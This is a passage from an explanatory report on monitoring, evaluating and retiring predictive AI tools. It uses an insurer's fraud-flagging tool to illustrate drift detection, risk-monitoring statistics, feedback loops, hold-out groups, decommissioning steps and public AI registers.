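A change plan works less well when the maker does not control the change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images. The paper considers devices that change because another company has updated the underlying model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA took comments until 19 October, but its page on *Considerations for the Regulation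 of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change.

### The 2026 guidance for US banks

US bank regulators leave it to banks to approve new versions. On 17 April 2026, three agencies issued the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced guidance from 2011 (SR 11-7). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

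| | FDA change plan | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a change | The FDA, in advance, if the plan describes it | The bank |
| How the organisation tests it | By the methods in the plan | By methods the bank chooses to suit the model's risk |
| When it tests | Before releasing each change | Usually before first use, then at intervals that depend partly on how often and how much the model changes |
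| If the organisation departs from it | The change may need a new application | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

Under SR 26-2, a bank with an urgent need can use a model before testing is complete if it tells the people concerned about the limitations and adds controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The insurer could adopt the same rule for emergency fixes, with each approval expiring after a few weeks. The guidance also recommends extra analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose. Banks are expected to test vendors' models too, even when a vendor keeps the code and data secret.

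SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI, except for generative AI and agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank can therefore follow the guidance when it scores loan applications with a conventional model, but it has to work out its own controls if it uses a language model to read them. Supervisors can still act if poor control of any model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

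The exclusion covers the tools whose versions a bank may find hardest to control, because a vendor often runs them and can change them. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced that it and the other two agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents.

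## Monitoring a released tool and retiring it

Version 1 of the insurer's tool can get worse even if it stays exactly as the chief risk officer approved it, because the claims, records and people around it change. The insurer has to notice this from limited evidence, decide whether it matters, and eventually retire the tool, with few instructions for doing so. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that regulators of medical tools encourage monitoring but offer little specific guidance on how to do it, and that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise.

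### How an unchanged tool gets worse

Drift is a change in the cases or outcomes a tool meets after release. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, distinguishes three types:

| Type | What changes | Example at the insurer | Visible without outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | The mix of cases | A hailstorm brings in hundreds of roof claims | Yes |
| Prior probability shift | The share of positive cases | Bad claims rise from 7% to 12% | Partly |
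| Concept drift | What the same features mean | Repairers learn to forge complete-looking invoices | No |

A change in how data is recorded can look like drift even when the claims themselves are the same. For example, if a new claim form fills in missing invoice dates with today's date, the tool can no longer use a missing date as a warning sign, and that was one of its best.

Staff can also change how they use the tool. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from a tool that predicts hospital readmissions. Doctors might consult it only for difficult patients, or too early in a hospital stay. At the insurer, handlers might start dismissing flags. The tool's scores would be as good as before, but the insurer would pay more bad claims. The insurer therefore has to track both the tool's errors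 and the share of bad claims that handlers catch.

Some shifts in data do not make a model less accurate. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, trained a model on Californian survey data to predict income, then applied it to data from Washington, DC and South Dakota, which differed from California's by similar amounts. The model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

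Alarms based on inputs or scores alone can't separate these two cases. A common one in finance is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each score band with the share at approval. For each band, analysts multiply the change in share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old one, then add up the results. If a hailstorm raised the share of flagged claims from 15% to 35%, the index would be:

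0.20 × ln(0.35 ÷ 0.15) − 0.20 × ln(0.65 ÷ 0.85) = 0.22

Solozobov reports that practitioners usually treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift. The insurer would know that its claims had changed, but not whether the tool was making more mistakes. It should audit more claims before deciding whether to switch the flags off.

### Risk monitoring step by step

Risk monitoring raises an alarm only when the error rate itself has risen. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe the standard method, which Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022. The insurer could apply it in four steps:

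1. Set an upper bound on the error rate at approval. In the audit of 4,000 claims, the tool missed 56 bad claims and wrongly flagged 372 sound ones, an error rate of 10.7%. A simple margin is √(ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n), where n is the number of claims and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. With δ at 5%, the margin is 1.9 points and the upper bound is 12.6%.
2. Choose a tolerance, meaning a rise too small to act on. With a tolerance of 3 points, the alarm line is 15.6%.
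3. Audit 100 random claims a week after release. Each week, analysts calculate the average error rate since release and a lower bound on it, using a bound that stays valid at every look, like the stopping rule in the pilot.
4. Raise the alarm when the lower bound passes the alarm line.

Suppose the tool is now wrong on about 20% of claims. After 500 audited claims with 100 errors, the lower bound is about 14.3%, so there is no alarm. After 1,000 claims with 200 errors, the bound is about 15.7%, and the alarm goes off. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%.

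Like the pilot's stopping rule, the method reacts slowly after a long good period, so it needs restarting from time to time. If the error rate stayed at 10.7% for a year and then jumped to 20%, the average since release would take more than 13 months after the jump to pass 15.6%.

The choice of error measure matters too. A tool that flagged nothing would be wrong about only 7% of claims, so this measure would make a total failure look like an improvement. The method works with any measure that runs from 0 to 1, so the insurer could count a missed bad claim as 1 and a false flag as 0.03, in proportion to their costs of $400 and $12. The approved tool would then score 1.7% and a tool that flagged nothing 7%. The simple margin of 1.9 points is too wide for such small numbers, so analysts would need a formula that gives a narrower one.

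### Adding predicted outcomes to a few true ones

Audits are expensive, so Zhang and colleagues combine a few true outcomes with many predicted ones. In their method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, they use a second model to predict the outcomes of unaudited cases and the audited cases to measure that model's error.

Suppose auditors check 100 random claims and the second model judges another 1,500. By the second model's verdicts, the tool is wrong about 12% of the 1,500. On the 100 audited claims, auditors find that the tool was wrong about 16, but the second model's verdicts would have given only 11. The second model therefore understates the error rate by about 5 points, and the corrected estimate is 17%. The general formula is:

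estimate = true error rate on audited cases + η × (predicted error rate on unaudited cases − predicted error rate on audited cases)

The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. When η is 0, the estimate uses only the audits. In this example it is 1. Analysts set η from earlier data, giving it a higher value the more closely the second model's verdicts track the auditors'.

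Any consistent bias in the second model cancels out because it affects audited and unaudited claims equally. If the model usually agrees with the auditors, the estimate also varies less than one based on 100 audits alone, so the lower bound is closer to the average and can reach the alarm line sooner.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier that received increasingly noisy pictures and on a small language model that received harder questions. At each step, the monitor received one case with its true outcome and 15 without.

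| Test | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm using true outcomes only | Alarm with predictions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Language model | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The predictions shortened the delay by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. A rival method that used no true outcomes never raised an alarm in the first test. In the language-model test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five second models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Current models are much better, so they might shorten the delay further. The researchers accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make every method slower to raise one.

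The limit on false alarms holds however bad the second model is, provided the organisation collects true outcomes for a random sample of the cases that model judges, with at least one sampled case at every step. A poor second model can still delay the alarm, because adding its predictions widens the range the estimate can take, and the bound has to allow for that.

### Auditing more when the cases change

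Another way to save audits is to do most of them when the inputs change. Under Cao's rule, a shift in the inputs triggers intensive auditing, but only audited outcomes can raise the alarm. With a normal budget of one audit per 100 cases, the rule detected harmful shifts in the income data after about 1,100 to 2,000 cases. The best of three rules that ignored the inputs took about 3.5 times as long. With one audit per 500 cases, it took 12 to 13 times as long as Cao's rule.

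The rule has two weaknesses. After the harmless shift in Washington, it required auditing more than 99% of outcomes, because nothing capped the extra auditing. And when Cao raised the error rate without changing the inputs, the rule failed to detect the rise within 200,000 cases in 153 of 500 runs at the larger budget and 458 of 500 at the smaller one. A hybrid rule that also audited some cases regardless of their inputs missed the rise in no runs at the larger budget and four at the smaller one.

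The insurer could copy the hybrid by auditing a small random sample every week and adding more when the mix of claims shifts, up to a fixed number its auditors can handle.

### Outcomes that arrive months late

The insurer's audits take three weeks. A tool that predicted which claims would end in court might wait more than a year for its first outcomes, and all the methods above would have nothing to work with in the meantime. Solozobov calls this the blind period and lists seven kinds of proxy, or indirect sign, that an organisation can watch until outcomes arrive:

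| Proxy | What it can reveal | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | A new mix of cases | Fraudsters keep their claims looking normal |
| Distribution of inputs | A new mix of cases | The inputs stay the same but mean something different |
| The model's uncertainty | Unfamiliar cases | The model is confident and wrong |
| Disagreement between models | Unstable decisions | All the models share the same fault |
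| Complaints, overrides and escalations | Problems that have already reached people | Seasons or staffing also affect the numbers |
| Outcomes that arrive early | Likely final results | Early outcomes are untypical, or reporting speeds change |
| Approximate outcomes from rules or other data | A rough error rate | Errors build up without checks against true outcomes |

Early outcomes are often the most useful of these, because they are real outcomes. If 40% of bad claims usually come to light within 30 days, an insurer that finds 28 in that time can expect about 70 in total. But if a backlog means that only 30% come to light in that time, the insurer will find 21 and expect about 53. Bad claims will seem to have fallen by a quarter, although only the speed of the work has changed.

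Solozobov tested the first three proxies on 590,540 online payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The first 30 days served as the reference, and the later payments formed five test periods. Solozobov changed the inputs, the outcomes, or both. The proxies detected the change in all five periods when the inputs changed, but in none when only the outcomes did.

The second result follows from the design, since identical inputs must produce identical signals, but it still fairly illustrates a limit of these proxies. The perfect score is less convincing because the injected changes were large and Solozobov counted a detection whenever the monitoring score differed from its value on the same payments without the change. A real organisation has no unchanged copy of its cases to compare with, so it would have to distinguish drift from ordinary variation.

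An organisation can therefore use proxies to decide when to investigate, but they can't establish that a tool still works. Solozobov recommends checking true outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest gap the organisation can tolerate. When outcomes take a long time to appear, that might mean paying an expert to judge a random sample early.

### When a warning prevents the harm it predicted

Even prompt and complete outcome data can mislead if the tool has changed the outcomes. This happens when a tool predicts an event that people then try to prevent. The insurer's claims tool mostly avoids this problem, because flagging a claim doesn't affect whether an invoice was missing.

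Suppose the insurer uses a second tool to predict which homes will have a burst pipe this winter, and sends a plumber to every home the tool flags. The tool flags 100 of 1,000 homes. Without a visit, pipes would burst in 40 of the flagged homes and in 20 of the other 900. A visit prevents three bursts in four.

| | Without visits | With visits |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the 100 flagged homes | 40 | 10 |
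| Bursts in the 900 other homes | 20 | 20 |
| Share of flags that look correct | 40% | 10% |
| Share of bursts that the tool flagged | 67% | 33% |

The tool has halved the number of bursts, but its accuracy appears to have fallen sharply. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe the same effect with warnings of septic shock, and note that the models paired with the best treatments may look the least accurate. An insurer that judged the tool by the 10% alone might withdraw a good tool. Retraining the tool on the new records could be as bad. It would learn that the flagged homes were fairly safe and stop flagging them, and their pipes would burst again.

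*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a self-negating loop. In a self-fulfilling loop, acting on the prediction makes it come true. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that gives a group of transplant patients a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves a life-support machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get it and die. The next version, trained on those deaths, gives such patients a 0% chance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a model can do harm while its measured performance stays good, and that worse performance after release may mean the model is helping. Accuracy after release, whether high or low, is therefore hard to interpret unless the organisation knows what staff did with the predictions.

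### Measuring accuracy when people act on the output

An organisation can find out in advance whether it will have this problem. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign predictions to cases at random before anyone builds a model, then test whether the outcomes differ. If a and b are the outcome rates under the two predictions, their estimate of the number of cases per group, at the usual 5% level, is:

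n = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

If plumbers visited homes at random, visits would cut the burst rate from 6% to 1.5%, and the required sample size n would be about 137. If visits cut the rate only to 5%, n would be about 4,000. These figures are minimums, because at these sizes the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires roughly twice as many homes. Giving doctors random predictions about who is dying would be harmful, unlike sending plumbers to random homes.

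After release, the most direct remedy is a hold-out group, a random set of cases for which nobody acts on the tool's output. The insurer could send no plumber to one in ten flagged homes. To measure the 40% burst rate to within 10 points, it would need about 92 such homes. Pipes would burst in about 37 of them instead of nine, flooding 28 more households.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, weigh this cost for medical tools. The patients in the group may lose a useful warning, but without a hold-out group, retraining could make the scores worse for everyone. They compare three ways to choose the group:

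- Random selection gives the most representative data and doesn't single out any group of patients, but it usually means not asking for consent.
- Random selection of whole hospitals or areas treats everyone in one place alike, but care then depends on where people live.
- Volunteers have made their own choice, but they are rarely typical of all patients.

Chislett and colleagues argue that hold-out groups are generally necessary, but they accept that some harms are too serious even for volunteers. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) also defends hold-out groups, mainly because it finds no workable alternative in many settings, and considers them more acceptable when the harm to each person is small. The insurer's hold-out group is easier to justify because the insurer could repair any flood damage at no cost to the household, while a hospital can't do the same for a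 patient whose septic shock it failed to prevent.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a statistical correction that withholds nothing. It has two steps:

1. Estimate how much the tool changed the overall rate of the event. Visits went from 0% to 10% of homes, and each visit prevented 0.3 bursts on average, so the burst rate changed by −0.3 × 10%, or −3 points.
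2. Divide that change by the share of homes flagged, and subtract the result from the observed share of correct flags: 10% − (−3% ÷ 10%) = 40%.

In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true values, while the uncorrected estimate of the share of flags that were correct was off by as much as 65%.

The correction depends on knowing how well the action works. Suppose the tool broke down and flagged homes at random. Without visits, only 6 of every 100 flagged homes would have a burst, and visits would cut that to 1.5. An analyst who still assumed that each visit prevented 0.3 bursts would report that 31.5% of flags were correct and miss the failure. So the analyst has to estimate the effect separately for homes with different risks. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether such an estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated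 cases.

A third approach uses people who went untreated anyway. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) proposes checking predictions against outcomes among untreated patients with similar features. At the insurer, the equivalent would be flagged homes whose owners declined the visit. The comparison fails if owners declined because they had just replaced their pipes, a change missing from the tool's data. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* likewise warns against using untreated people as a ready-made hold-out group.

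A small random hold-out group seems the best choice where the harm is minor and the organisation can remedy it. If the harm is serious, the organisation has to rely on corrections instead, and should report them under a range of assumptions about how well the action works.

### Grounds for retirement

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* expects some models to have a short life, because they deteriorate beyond repair, something better comes along, or the organisation's needs or practice change. The insurer might retire its claims tool for any of these reasons:

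| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| No measurable benefit | Handlers catch as many bad claims without flags as with them |
| Harm that it cannot reduce | After two attempted fixes, the tool still delays too many sound paper claims |
| A better alternative | A new online form rejects claims with missing invoices |
| Lost vendor support | The supplier stops issuing security fixes |
| Changed law or purpose | A new law bars one of the tool's data sources |
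| Expired approval | 30 June 2028 passes without a renewal |

The first ground is the hardest to establish, because after a year nobody knows how well handlers would do without the tool. To find out, the insurer could withhold flags from 100 random claims a week. If the flags still raise the catch rate from 71% to 80%, handlers would miss about 0.6 more bad claims a week. But only about seven of those 100 claims would be bad, so collecting the 390 bad claims used in the pilot's calculation would take 56 weeks. An insurer that wants an answer at each yearly renewal has to start as soon as it releases the tool.

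A non-AI change, such as the online form, can also be a better alternative. If the form eliminates most missing invoices, the AI tool may find too few to justify its running costs and false alarms.

Unlike the other grounds for turning off a tool's flags, an expired approval is not evidence against the tool. The flags are turned off because nobody has reviewed the case for keeping them, and a later review can restore them. Memorandum M-25-21 also requires US federal agencies to stop any high-impact use of AI that does not meet its minimum practices.

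### Taking the tool out of use

If the tool is doing harm, the insurer switches it off first and sorts out the rest afterwards, as in a rollback. Otherwise it has time for an orderly withdrawal:

1. **Decision.** The chief risk officer records the reason, the last day of use and the person in charge of the withdrawal.
2. **Fallback staffing.** The insurer hides the flags on a tenth of claims, then on half, while auditors measure how handlers do. People who have worked with flags for two years may catch only 60% of bad claims unaided, instead of the 71% they caught before. The insurer then has to retrain them before the last day. If the tool also pays claims alone, it has to recruit handlers first.
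3. **Open cases.** Handlers deal with undecided claims as they would in a rollback. Customers who are disputing an earlier decision still get an explanation of the tool's part in it.
4. **Connections.** Engineers close the tool's access to customer data and look for anything else that uses its scores. The fraud team may have built a weekly report on them without telling anyone.
5. **Records.** The insurer keeps the approvals, audits and logs until the last date on which a customer, court or regulator could question a decision, then deletes them. If the supplier hosts the tool, it copies the logs before the contract ends. The log of inputs and scores matters more than the model file, which may no longer run in five years.
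6. **Notice.** The insurer tells staff and affected customers what replaces the tool and from when. A public body also updates its public register.
7. **Follow-up.** Auditors keep checking random claims for three months, because the replacement process can have faults too.

### Public records of what is in use

Most US federal agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget, defines four stages:

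| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | The use is in development or acquisition |
| Pilot | The agency has deployed it in a limited test or pilot capacity |
| Deployed | The agency actively authorises or uses it to support its functions or mission |
| Retired | It was in the previous year's inventory, but the agency has since stopped developing or using it |

Observation-only running has no status of its own, so an agency could plausibly list it as pre-deployment or as a pilot. The "retired" status covers both a tool that affected thousands of people and a project that never left development.

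An agency must list a retired use in one more inventory and can then drop it. It can't leave a use out of the public inventory just to avoid embarrassment. Agencies must never reuse a retired use's identifier, which helps OMB follow each use from year to year. The public may not be able to do the same, because agencies can remove the identifier column from the version they publish. The required information also doesn't include when or why a use ended.

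The Dutch Algorithm Register can keep an entry visible for much longer. Utrecht municipality's entry *Anti-fraud* describes an algorithm that gave staff information for detecting fraud in work and income services, as part of a project in the Overvecht neighbourhood. The algorithm is listed as "Out of use", with a start date of January 2021 and an end date of March 2022. The entry was still public in September 2025, when the municipality last changed it.

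A resident whom the municipality investigated in 2021 can therefore learn that it had such an algorithm then. The entry leaves out why the municipality stopped using the algorithm, whether it found any fraud, how many people it affected and what became of its records. It is still written in the present tense, and it lists the safeguards against discrimination but not whether they worked. Utrecht would have had the answers to hand when it switched the algorithm off, and could have included most of them in a few more lines.
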